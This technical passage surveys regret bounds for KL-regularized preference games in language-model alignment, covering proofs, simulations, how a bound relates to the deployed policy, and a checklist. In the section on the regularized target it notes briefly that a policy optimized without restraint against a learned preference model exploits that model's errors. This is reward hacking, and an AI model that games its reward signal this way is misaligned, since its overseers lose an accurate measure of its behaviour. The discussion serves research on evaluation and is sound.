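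Wu and colleagues were the first to prove a logarithmic bound for general preferences. Let P̂ be the fitted preference model, π̂ the learner's main policy (the equilibrium policy under P̂), and ν the true best response to π̂. The gap of π̂ is 1/2 − J_η(π̂, ν).

They first replace the 1/2. Let α be the policy that does best against ν. The true equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, and α does at least as well against ν, so

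gap ≤ J_η(α, ν) − J_η(π̂, ν)

Both scores now have the same opponent, ν, whose penalty cancels. This leaves a one-player problem with an ordinary reward, where a response a earns f(a) = P(a beats ν). The remaining question is how much less regularized reward π̂ gets than α.

Both policies have the Gibbs form, meaning that they reweight π0 by an exponential. The weights are exp(η·f(a)) for α and exp(η·f̂(a)) for π̂, where f̂(a) = P̂(a beats π̂). So π̂ is the policy that would be optimal if the rewards were f̂ instead of f. A lemma from earlier work on KL-regularized bandits then limits the loss to

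η · average of (f̂(a) − f(a))²

with the average taken over a policy of the same form. No first-order term appears because α is optimal for f.

The reward f̂ uses estimated probabilities and has π̂ as the opponent, whereas f uses true probabilities and has ν. Both differences shrink as the estimate improves. The opponents get closer because π̂ is its own best response under P̂, so it reweights π0 by exp(−η·P̂(π̂ beats b)), while ν reweights π0 by exp(−η·P(π̂ beats b)). The two policies therefore differ only because P̂ differs from P.

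The rest of the proof expresses both errors in terms of the comparisons the algorithm makes. The Gibbs form keeps every policy involved within a factor of exp(η) of π0, so each change of policy introduces an exponential factor. The eluder coefficient, written d_E, then bounds the sum of the squared errors over all rounds.

The theorem gives max-regret of order exp(η)·d_E·log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate models and δ the probability of failure. However, the proof ends with a larger expression:

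4η·exp(3η)·(4η²·exp(6η) + 1)·d_E·log(NT/δ)

For large η, this factor grows like η³·exp(9η), which explains why Lee and colleagues quote the bound with exp(9η) in their main text and with exp(η) in an appendix. The proof supports the longer expression. Wu and colleagues say their theorem concerns growth with T, but anyone choosing η needs the full factor. At η = 1, the full factor is about 130,000, while exp(η) is 2.7. Most of the exponent comes from bounding the distance between π̂ and ν.

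Factors this large don't change the growth rate, but they make the bound useless for runs of ordinary length. With d_E = 10, a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, the bound on the average gap per round falls below 1 only after about 35 million rounds.

### A proof for any strongly convex penalty

The KL proof depends on an exponential formula for best responses, which other penalties lack. Lee and colleagues found an argument that doesn't need this formula. It uses their bilinear model, in which a response with features φ beats one with features φ' with probability μ(φᵀΘφ'). Both Θ and the learner's estimate Θ̂ are skew-symmetric (Θᵀ = −Θ).

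The aim is to bound X, the gap of π̂. Let E = Θ − Θ̂ be the error, and let e be the average of ‖Eφ‖² over responses from π̂. Let L be an upper limit on the slope and curvature of μ. For the logistic curve, we can take L = 1/4. Let β be 1 divided by the strength of the penalty's convexity, so β = 1 for the KL divergence.

Under the estimated preferences, π̂ is an equilibrium policy, so it scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, including ν. Writing Ĵ_η for the score under the estimate, we get

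X ≤ Ĵ_η(π̂, ν) − J_η(π̂, ν)

Both scores use the same two policies, so the penalties cancel. As in Ye and colleagues' proof, the gap is at most the error in one predicted win rate. Here that error is the average of μ(φᵀΘ̂φ') − μ(φᵀΘφ'), where φ comes from π̂ and φ' from ν.

A Taylor expansion splits this difference into a first-order term, −μ'(φᵀΘφ')·φᵀEφ', and a remainder of at most (L/2)(φᵀEφ')². Feature vectors have length at most 1, so |φᵀEφ'| is at most ‖Eφ‖, and the remainder is at most Le/2 on average.

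Only the first-order part could make the gap proportional to the error. If the opponent also played π̂, every pair of responses would be as likely as its reverse. Reversing a pair flips the sign of φᵀEφ', because E is skew-symmetric, but leaves the slope of μ unchanged, because μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1. Each pair would therefore cancel its reverse, and the first-order part would average to zero.

The first-order part can therefore differ from zero only as far as ν differs from π̂. For a given φ, its size is at most L‖Eφ‖, so replacing π̂ with ν as the opponent changes its average by at most L‖Eφ‖ times the distance between the two policies. Let D² be the average squared distance over prompts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first-order part is then at most L·D·√e in size.

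Strong convexity limits D. A policy that is far from its best response has a large gap, and the lower bound on the gap from the definition of the measure can be rewritten as D² ≤ 2ηβX. Putting the pieces together gives

X ≤ L·√(2ηβXe) + Le/2

The gap now appears on both sides. A small gap means that π̂ and ν are close, which makes the first-order part small, which in turn lowers the bound on the gap. To solve for X, note that the square-root term is the geometric mean of X and 2L²ηβe, so it is at most their average, X/2 + L²ηβe. Subtracting X/2 from both sides and doubling gives

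X ≤ L(2Lηβ + 1)·e

With L = 1/4, β = η = 1 and e = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.00375.

Lee and colleagues also derive a bound that does not depend on η, X ≤ L(√e + e/2), which is about 0.026 in the same example. They assume that the distance D is at most 1, but it can be as large as 2 when two policies have no responses in common. The bound still holds because the slope of μ never exceeds L, so the predicted win rate is off by at most L·√e, which is slightly smaller, at 0.025.

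If e falls by a factor of 100, the quadratic bound does too, but the linear one falls only by a factor of about 10. With a logistic μ and a KL penalty, the quadratic bound is lower than L·√e whenever √e is below 1/(1 + η/2). This threshold is 1/6 at η = 10 but only 1/501 at η = 1,000, so under weak regularization the learner needs a very accurate estimate before the penalty helps.

In the two-response game, the quadratic bound can be much larger than the true gap. When A and B are evenly matched and have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, an error of 0.1 in the learner's estimate of the score between them makes e equal to 0.01. The bound at η = 1 is then again 0.00375, but the true gap is 0.00008.

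### What the argument needs

The cancellation holds for any preference model, whether or not it uses features. The error P̂ − P changes sign when two responses swap places, so it averages to zero when both responses are drawn from π̂. The same steps give X ≤ 2ηβw², where w is the largest error in the predicted win rate of π̂ against any single response. In the two-response example, this bound is 0.0003, much closer to the true gap.

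But w covers every response, including those the learner has never seen, so keeping it small requires something like the shared features of the bilinear model.

The proof covers every strongly convex penalty, but β can differ greatly between them. Distance here means the sum of absolute differences in probability. For the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (π(a) − π0(a))²/π0(a), β is 1/2, so the bound is slightly better than for KL. For half the sum of squared differences from π0, β equals the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the quadratic bound is too loose to be useful, although the linear bound still holds.

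### Adding up the rounds

The theorem bounds the gap in a round by that round's error e. A regret bound also requires showing that the errors shrink quickly enough. Lee and colleagues do this in three steps for greedy sampling, where the second response comes from an exploration policy ρ.

The first step is to relate e to the comparisons the learner makes. The policy ρ covers every direction in feature space with strength at least C_min. So for a given φ, the squared error in the score, (φᵀEφ')², averages at least C_min·‖Eφ‖² when the second response is drawn from ρ. This means e is at most 1/C_min times the average squared error on comparisons like those in the data.

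Next, they bound that squared error by the product of two quantities. The first is the total squared error on past comparisons, which stays within order d²·log T, where d is the number of features. The second measures how much the new comparison differs from past ones. If the learner made the same comparison every round, it would be about 1/t in round t and add up to about log T. Since Θ has d² entries, its total over any sequence of comparisons is at most of order d²·log T. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the squared errors over all rounds add up to at most order d⁴·(log T)².

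The bound on the second quantity applies to the comparisons that the learner happened to draw, but the regret depends on an average over those it might have drawn. The last step of the proof uses Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a running total can stray from its expected value, to show that the two totals differ by at most a constant factor and a small extra term. According to the paper, Ji and colleagues (2026), who studied KL-regularized bandits with a finite set of actions, handled a similar sum with a method that adds doubly logarithmic terms.

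With high probability, max-regret is then at most of order

η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min

for a KL penalty. The linear bound gives d²·√(T/C_min)·log T. Both hold for the same run of the same algorithm, so the learner doesn't have to know which is smaller.

These expressions omit a factor that depends on how one-sided the preferences can be. The factor is 1/κ in the first bound and 1/√κ in the second, where κ is the smallest slope of μ over the possible scores. If no response beats another more than 80% of the time, 1/κ is about 6. If some responses win 99.3% of the time (a score of 5 on the logistic curve), 1/κ is about 150. When μ is nearly flat, even a large error in the score barely changes the win rate, so the labels provide little information about the score.

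In explore-then-commit, e is of order r/(C_min⁴·T₀) after T₀ exploratory rounds, apart from logarithms, where 2r is the limit on the rank of Θ. Each remaining round adds about ηe to the regret, and the exploratory rounds together add about T₀. These two contributions balance when T₀ is about √(ηrT)/C_min², so the regret is also of that order. Using the linear bound instead gives regret of order (r·T²/C_min⁴)^(1/3), the T^(2/3) growth typical of this kind of algorithm.

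Which of these two values of T₀ is better depends on η and T. At the shortest horizon T for which the theorem holds, the quadratic bound gives the lower regret only if η is below about the cube root of the number of features d, which is 4.6 when d is 100, and this limit rises as T grows.

The calculation also assumes that each exploratory round adds at most a constant to the regret. This is true if ρ is π0, whose penalty is zero. But the main policy is also ρ during this phase, so any penalty on ρ counts toward the regret. If ρ has a divergence of 1 from π0 and η is 0.1, each exploratory round adds between 9.5 and 10.5.

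### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants, the factor κ and, for explore-then-commit, logarithms. Nayak et al. and Yang et al. bound full regret, which is never smaller than max-regret, and k is the number of features they use to describe a pair of responses.

| Work | Penalty | Main assumptions | Order of the bound on max-regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | KL | The true model is one of N candidates | √T, according to Wu and colleagues |
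| Wu and colleagues | KL | The same | η³·exp(9η)·d_E·log(NT/δ) for large η |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | Any strongly convex | Bilinear model with a logistic curve; ρ covers all features | The smaller of η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min and d²·√(T/C_min)·log T |
| Lee and colleagues, explore-then-commit | Any strongly convex | Bilinear model of low rank; ρ covers all features; long runs | √(ηrT)/C_min² or (r·T²/C_min⁴)^(1/3), depending on T₀ |
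| Nayak and colleagues | KL | Payoffs linear in pair features | The smaller of η·k²·(log T)² and k·√T·log T |
| Yang and colleagues | KL or none | Payoffs linear in pair features | k·√T, up to logarithms |

The first row is the least certain, because Wu and colleagues' comparison table gives only a sample complexity for Ye and colleagues and leaves the regret entry blank.

Since C_min can't exceed 1/d, the logarithmic bound for greedy sampling is at least of order η·d⁵·(log T)². With d = 100 features, d⁵ is ten billion. The bound for explore-then-commit has no separate factor of d, but it still depends on the number of features because 1/C_min² is at least d².

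To compare the first two logarithmic bounds, Lee and colleagues applied the theorem of Wu and colleagues to the bilinear model. The eluder coefficient then grows with log T, so the older bound also becomes proportional to (log T)². It grows with d³·r, while the newer bound grows with at least d⁵. The older bound needs no exploration policy, but it keeps the exponential factor in η. Neither bound is better in every case, and the older one could be smaller when there are very many features and regularization is strong.

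Low rank also does little to improve the older bound. Lee and colleagues prove that for a linear μ, a standard version of the eluder measure is at least of order d² even at the lowest rank, because an adversary can ask about one pair of features at a time, and each answer gives no information about the other pairs.

If μ is linear, the bilinear model is a special case of the model used by Nayak and colleagues, with k = d² pair features, each the product of one feature from each response. Their bound then becomes η·d⁴·(log T)², with no factor of 1/C_min. Their algorithm explores deliberately, and their analysis requires a KL penalty. Greedy sampling is simpler and its proof allows other penalties, but it relies on the coverage assumption and its bound is larger by a factor of at least d.

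Yang and colleagues prove a √T regret bound even when the game has a KL penalty. Their analysis uses the penalty only to compute equilibria faster, so it does not bound regret by the squared error. A √T bound in this literature may therefore come from the proof technique rather than the difficulty of the game.

### Simulations

Lee and colleagues tested greedy sampling on random games with a logistic μ, a KL penalty and a single prompt. One set of games had 5 features and 20 responses, and the other had 10 features and 40. In both, Θ had rank 2, and π0 and the exploration policy were uniform. They tried values of η from 0.01 to 10,000, ran each game for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

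Cumulative max-regret closely followed a log T curve at η = 0.01 and followed a √T curve at η = 1,000. As η increased, the regret after 10,000 rounds first rose in proportion to η and then leveled off. This pattern would be expected if regret followed the smaller of two bounds, one proportional to η and the other independent of it.

These results support the predicted shape, but the bounds are too large to test at this scale. With 5 features, the best possible C_min and η = 1, the smaller of the two bounds is about 42,000 before constants, more than four times the number of rounds. Strong regularization also makes the task easy. By the closed form, the gap of π0 is at most η/8, so at η = 0.01 a learner that never moved from π0 would have a max-regret of at most 12.5 over the whole run.

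The theory also predicts that the change from log T to √T comes at a smaller η when there are more features. Setting the two bounds equal, again with the best possible C_min and ignoring constants, gives an η of about 0.24 for 5 features and 0.05 for 10. But the second set of games also had twice as many responses and a Θ with twice the norm, so comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of the number of features.

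### How much lower could the bounds go?

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on regularized max-regret, but the two-response game gives a rough one. When A and B are almost evenly matched, no method can reliably estimate h with an error much smaller than 1/(2√t) after t comparisons. Each policy that gives both responses corresponds to some estimate of h, and its gap is about η/8 times the squared error of that estimate. The expected gap in round t is therefore at least about η/(32t), so max-regret grows at least as fast as (η/32)·log T.

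So growth of order log T is unavoidable, and so is a factor of η when η is small compared with √T. This calculation does not show that the second logarithm, the exponential factors or the high powers of d are necessary. At η = 1 and T = 10,000, the lower bound is about 0.3, a tiny fraction of any upper bound.

The penalty improves the worst case but does not make regret grow more slowly in every game. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time. Without a penalty, a learner that keeps comparing the two soon stops making mistakes, so its total regret stays bounded. With the penalty, it has to match exact proportions that depend on h, which it never estimates perfectly, so its regret keeps growing like log T.

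### The same effect with fixed data

Squared errors also help a learner that can't collect new comparisons. Without a penalty, the gap typically shrinks like 1/√n with n data points, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the gap depends on the squared error, it shrinks like 1/n, and halving it takes only twice as much.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* proves a 1/n rate for games with several steps, where previous results gave 1/√n. Its algorithm works backward from the last step, fitting the value of each pair of actions and then computing the regularized equilibrium. Earlier methods explicitly lowered the estimated value of poorly covered actions. The KL penalty makes this unnecessary, because an action that the reference policy rarely takes stays rare in the learned policy. The data still have to cover every match in which at most one player departs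 from equilibrium.

The paper also replaces the exact equilibrium computation with repeated small policy updates. These add an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of updates. The guarantee applies to the final policy instead of an average of all the policies.

Lee and colleagues point to a 2026 paper by Zhang, Chen and Jiang on one-step games. That paper also uses strong convexity to get fast rates without such corrections, but it relies on the exponential form of KL best responses. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their own argument could extend the result to other penalties.

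Wu and colleagues prove an offline result of this kind for preference games as well. To find a policy with a gap of at most ε, their algorithm needs

8η·(exp(2η) + 4η²·exp(8η))·C·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π0 and equals 1 if the data come from π0 itself. With C = 1, a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,000 comparisons at η = 0.1 and about 95 million at η = 1. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because at η = 0.1 the gap of π0 is already at most 0.0125.

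## Turning a regret bound into a statement about the deployed policy

A regret bound covers a whole run of learning, but a developer usually releases one model and wants to know how often it could lose. Suppose a theorem, with all its constants filled in, bounds regularized max-regret by 50 over 10,000 rounds. The average one-sided gap is then at most 50/10,000 = 0.005. To turn this into a statement about the released model, the developer still has to choose a policy, remove the penalty from the score and ask whether the regularized equilibrium was a good target.

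Most theorems give only an order of growth, so the first step is often to find the constants in the proof. The bounds can also fail with a small probability δ, and so can any result derived from them.

### Which policy to deploy

The average policy has the simplest guarantee. For each response, it picks one of the T policies at random and answers with that one, so its probability for any response is the average of theirs. Call it π̄ and fix an opponent q. The winning probability of π̄ against q is the average of the T policies' winning probabilities. Because the KL divergence is convex, the penalty on π̄ is no more than the average of their penalties. The opponent's penalty is the same throughout, so

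J_η(π̄, q) ≥ (1/T)·Σ_t J_η(π_t, q) ≥ (1/T)·Σ_t [1/2 − gap_η(π_t)] = 1/2 − max-regret(T)/T

This holds for every q, including the strongest, so the one-sided gap of π̄ is at most max-regret(T)/T. If a copy of π̄ plays the second role, the two-player gap is at most twice that. In the example, these bounds are 0.005 and 0.01. Theorists call this step online-to-batch conversion. Lee and colleagues prove the two-player version for any convex penalty. Their proof needs only Max-Nash regret because the opponent q stays the same in every round of the sum.

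The average policy takes a lot of memory to run. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 versions would need 140 terabytes. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMAL* that a developer would have to serve all the models at once, and they knew of nobody who had done so. Averaging the models' weights would produce a single model, but the proof does not cover that model, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights.

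A simpler option is to pick one round at random and deploy its policy permanently. The expected gap is again at most 0.005, but the chosen policy's gap may be larger. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 0.05 with probability at least 90%.

At least one policy must be no worse than the average, so some round has a gap of at most 0.005. Ye and colleagues would find such a round with a validation set, but the label count in their theorem excludes the labels this takes. Measuring a win rate with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 10,000 comparisons. Doing this for 10,000 policies against even one opponent each would take 100 million comparisons, while training used only 10,000. Selection is much more practical when the learner updates in large batches and has perhaps 20 candidates.

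The developer can't avoid this by validating with the latest fitted preference model. Under greedy sampling, the newest policy is the equilibrium of that model, so its estimated gap is zero and the developer would always select it.

People usually deploy the last policy, which a regret bound does not automatically cover. A learner with no gap for 9,900 rounds and a gap of 0.5 in each of the last 100 also has a regret of 50. Greedy sampling should do better, because its estimates generally improve with more data, but the proofs bound only the sum of the errors, not the error in the final round. Tiapkin and colleagues tracked the gap during training on synthetic preference games and found that it did not fall steadily for any of the baseline methods.

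Explore-then-commit is an exception. It uses the same policy in every round after the first T₀, so that policy's gap is at most the regret divided by T − T₀. With T₀ = 500 and a regret of 50, the last policy's gap is at most 0.0053.

Researchers who study how to compute equilibria pay more attention to the last policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that under mirror descent, a standard way to solve such games, the average policy approaches the unregularized equilibrium while the latest one keeps circling it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares six algorithms, three of which have guarantees only for the average policy. It also proves that the last policy's gap shrinks exponentially after an initial period. This result requires an equilibrium that gives every response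 some probability, which rules out any game with a response that loses to all the others.

These guarantees are stated in terms of update steps on a known preference function, so they don't include the error from learning preferences. Suppose a policy has a gap of g under the fitted model, and the model's prediction of its win rate against any response is off by at most w. The penalties are the same under the fitted and true preferences, so the policy's true gap is at most g + w. An exact solver reduces g to zero but doesn't change w.

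Whichever policy the developer picks, its average gap can change if users send a different mix of prompts. For example, a policy with a gap of 0.5 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest has an average gap of 0.005. If those prompts become ten times as common after release, the average rises to 0.05.

### Removing the penalty

A gap of 0.005 does not mean that the policy wins 49.5% of its comparisons with every opponent, because the score includes both penalties. Rearranging the regularized objective gives the actual win rate:

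P(π beats q) = J_η(π, q) + [KL(π, π0) − KL(q, π0)]/η

The first term is at least 1/2 − gap_η(π), so

P(π beats q) ≥ 1/2 − gap_η(π) − [KL(q, π0) − KL(π, π0)]/η

If the opponent is no further from π0 than the deployed policy, the last term cannot lower the guaranteed win rate, so the policy wins at least 49.5% of its comparisons with every such opponent. This may be the most useful way to read a regularized bound, because the result is about real win rates and the developer can estimate KL(π, π0) by sampling from the two models.

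Opponents further from π0 can do better. To cover all of them, Lee and colleagues drop the deployed policy's own divergence and replace the opponent's with D, the largest divergence that any allowed policy can have:

unregularized gap ≤ gap_η(π) + D/η

With 20 responses and a uniform π0, D is log 20, or about 3.0, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives the same response. The table shows the guaranteed win rates for a regularized gap of 0.005, leaving out any increase from the deployed policy's own divergence.

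| η | Opponents with a divergence of at most 0.5 | At most 1 | Any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.395 | 0.195 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.465 |
| 1,000 | 0.4945 | 0.494 | 0.492 |

Below an η of about 6, the guarantee against all opponents falls to zero.

The simple formula can be very pessimistic. Suppose one of the 20 responses beats each of the others every time, and the others are evenly matched. At η = 10, the regularized equilibrium policy gives the winning response 89% of the time. The strongest unpenalized opponent always gives that response and holds the equilibrium policy to a win rate of 44.3%. The simple formula, which uses D, guarantees only 20.0%, but the version that keeps the policy's own divergence of 2.31 guarantees 43.1%. That divergence is worth measuring before concluding that a bound is useless.

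### Why a larger η does not always help

Since the extra term is D/η, one might hope to remove it by raising η. This fails when the regret bound itself grows exponentially with η, as it does for the bound of Wu and colleagues. Over T rounds, the limit on unregularized regret has the form

A·exp(η)·(log T)² + D·T/η

where A collects factors that do not depend on η or T. Lee and colleagues prove that no choice of η, even one that depends on T, makes this sum grow as slowly as T^(1−γ) for any γ > 0. The second term would require η to be at least of order T^γ, and the first would then contain exp(T^γ), which eventually exceeds every power of T.

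The sum can still grow slightly more slowly than T. If η is half of log T, exp(η) is √T, and the penalty adds 2D/log T to the average gap. With 20 responses, the added amount is 0.65 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.29 after a billion. At η = 100, the penalty adds only 0.03, but exp(η) is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, far more than the number of comparisons anyone could collect.

Lee and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling avoids the problem under their coverage assumption. The bound is the smaller of two quantities, one proportional to η·(log T)² and the other to √T·log T. The second does not depend on η, so setting η = T reduces the total penalty, D·T/η, to D and gives unregularized regret of order √T·log T. Choosing η to balance the first quantity against the penalty gives the same order. The logarithmic rate holds only for the regularized game, and the bound for ordinary win rates grows as √T·log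 T.

For language models, the divergence is the larger obstacle. Ye and colleagues' two Gemma models had an average divergence of 456.4. If one is π0 and the other is the opponent, the simple formula guarantees a positive win rate only if η is above about 920. A guarantee of 45% would need an η of about 10,000, whereas their training run used the equivalent of η = 10.

An opponent's divergence can also exceed 456.4. An opponent that always gives one particular answer has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the probability of that answer under π0. If the answer is 500 tokens long and π0 gives each token a probability of 1/2, the divergence is already about 347, and less predictable text would raise it further. For most language models, a claim about every possible opponent therefore can't be made, but one about opponents no further from π0 than the released model still can.

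### Is the regularized equilibrium the right target?

Some researchers object to using the equilibrium of a regularized game as the target. Wang and colleagues argue that it does not accurately reflect human preferences, and that stronger regularization moves it further from the original equilibrium. Liu and colleagues object that it may not win at least half the time against every opponent, as the original equilibrium does. Chen and colleagues call the resulting bias unavoidable. The 20-response game supports these objections, since even an exact regularized equilibrium loses 55.7% of its comparisons with its strongest opponent, and more labels would not fix this.

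*Magnetic Preference Optimization* and *COMAL* propose much the same remedy. The learner solves the regularized game, adopts the solution as its new reference policy, and repeats. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* proves that, with exact solutions, each new reference is closer than the last to the equilibrium of the original, unregularized game. *COMAL* also proves convergence, assuming there is an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce.

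In the earlier game with two responses, where A beats B with probability 0.8, moving the reference amounts to weakening the penalty gradually. Solving the game once at η = 1 multiplies the odds of A by e^0.3. Ten such passes, each using the previous solution as its reference, multiply the odds by e³, as does solving the game once at η = 10.

Both groups report gains with language models. Wang and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety and used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the judge. Over three rounds, the win rate against the starting model rose from 51.8% to 79.5%, and the loss rate fell from 21.7% to 9.6%. A version with a fixed reference performed considerably worse. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 iterations, and it won more than half its comparisons with each model trained by an earlier method. Neither result proves that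 regularization misrepresents people's preferences. A moving reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so a fixed reference with a weaker penalty might have done as well.

The main reply is that nobody trains on true preferences. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RSPO* that self-play without a penalty over-optimizes an inaccurate preference model. They added a penalty to SPPO, a self-play method that lacks one, using a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for a Mistral model and from 38.8% to 43.7% for a Llama model, but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model. The usual KL penalty raised the unadjusted win rate, a KL penalty with the two policies swapped made responses shorter, and the Mistral model gained most from a combination of the two. Zhang and colleagues also found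 that regularizing toward the reference policy improved performance.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues compared a penalty with none, whereas Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of reference and kept a penalty in both. Together, the results suggest that some regularization helps but too much hurts, so the best η has to be found by experiment.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trains language models to search for comparisons where people clearly prefer one response but the preference model favors the other, so that people can label them. Optimizing a policy without restraint against the same preference model also rewards it for finding such errors, but the policy will exploit them instead of surfacing them for people to label.

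The two sides are partly answering different questions. The objection is about which policy is best when the preference probabilities are right, and the reply is about what happens when a learner optimizes an estimate of them. A developer can separate the two by asking whether they would still want the penalty if they knew the preferences exactly. If not, the penalty is only a training tool, and the unregularized gap is the right measure of the released model. If they would still want it, perhaps because the starting model is known to be safe or the raters are careless, the regularized gap is the right measure.

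### What experiments measure

Experiments with language models usually report win rates against fixed opponents, such as the 78% that Ye and colleagues' online model scored against their offline IPO model in 2024. (The caption of their results table names offline DPO as the opponent, but the column heading says IPO, and offline IPO scores exactly 0.5, as a model does against itself.)

Because one opponent beat the offline model that often, the offline model's unregularized gap was at least 0.28 on those prompts and under that judge. The result puts no upper limit on the online model's gap, because a different opponent might beat the online model easily. On AlpacaEval 2, the online model won only 17.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4's answers, so its gap under that benchmark's judge was at least 0.32 if the set of allowed opponents includes GPT-4.

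More recent experiments follow the same pattern. Tiapkin and colleagues compute the gap for synthetic games, but for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model they report only win rates between trained models. Their method won 53.4% of its comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO, so online IPO had an unregularized gap of at least 0.063, but the gap of their own method is unknown. Wang and colleagues plot the two-player gap only for Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and evaluate their language models with benchmarks and pairwise comparisons.

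The test closest to a real estimate of how easily a policy can be beaten comes from outside language modeling. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. The researchers measured how exploitable Solly was by freezing a version of it and training new agents to beat it. In a small three-player game, these agents earned about 1.0 per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against later versions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* trains language models as attackers, but they look for mistakes by the judge, so it does not estimate how easily a policy can be beaten.

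A similar test should be possible for a language model. Once the released policy π is frozen, each response has a single score, its probability of beating π. Cycles no longer matter, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary RLHF problem with that score as the reward:

1. Estimate KL(π, π0) by sampling from the released model.
2. Starting from π0, train an opponent q to beat π, with the same KL penalty.
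3. Have raters compare responses from π and q on new prompts, in random order.
4. Compute (win rate of q − 1/2) + [KL(π, π0) − KL(q, π0)]/η.

Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on π's regularized gap, since the strongest opponent does at least as well as q. Chen and colleagues' formula shows that without a penalty, the strongest opponent needs only one response per prompt, so the attacker can search for the response that most often beats π.

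Another attacker takes less compute because it needs no training. It samples n responses from π0 and returns the one that a preference model rates most likely to beat π. Ye and colleagues cite an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of this selection from π0, which is 1.84 for n = 16. Suppose KL(π, π0) is 3, η = 10, and this attacker with n = 16 wins 45% of its comparisons with π. The regularized gap is then at least −0.05 + (3 − 1.84)/10, or about 0.066. It is positive even though the attacker loses more often than it wins, because the attacker stays closer to π0 than π does.

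A low result is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the policy is hard to beat or that the attacker is weak. Running the same attack on an early version of the model, as the researchers did with Solly, helps distinguish the two. The final comparisons should also come from the raters whose preferences matter, because if the preference model used to train the attacker also scores the result, the attacker may win by exploiting that model's errors.

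### A checklist for a claimed bound

- Is the bound smaller than T/2 once the constants are included? If not, the average gap it allows is at least 1/2, which says nothing about win rates.
- Does it cover the policy that the developer will release? A bound on regret covers the average policy, and one on the best round still requires a way to find that round.
- How does it depend on η? Put in the value used in training, and look for factors such as exp(η) that the headline rate leaves out.
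- How far is the released model from π0, and how far away are the opponents that matter? Without these divergences, a regularized gap can't be converted into a win rate.
- Do the proof's assumptions hold for this model? Check whether the candidate preference models include the true one, whether the exploration policy covers the features, and whether the developer can actually compute the equilibrium.
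- Whose preferences does P describe? A small gap under a learned judge may not be small under human raters.
- Did anyone train an opponent to beat the released model? Wins over a few existing models do not limit its gap.
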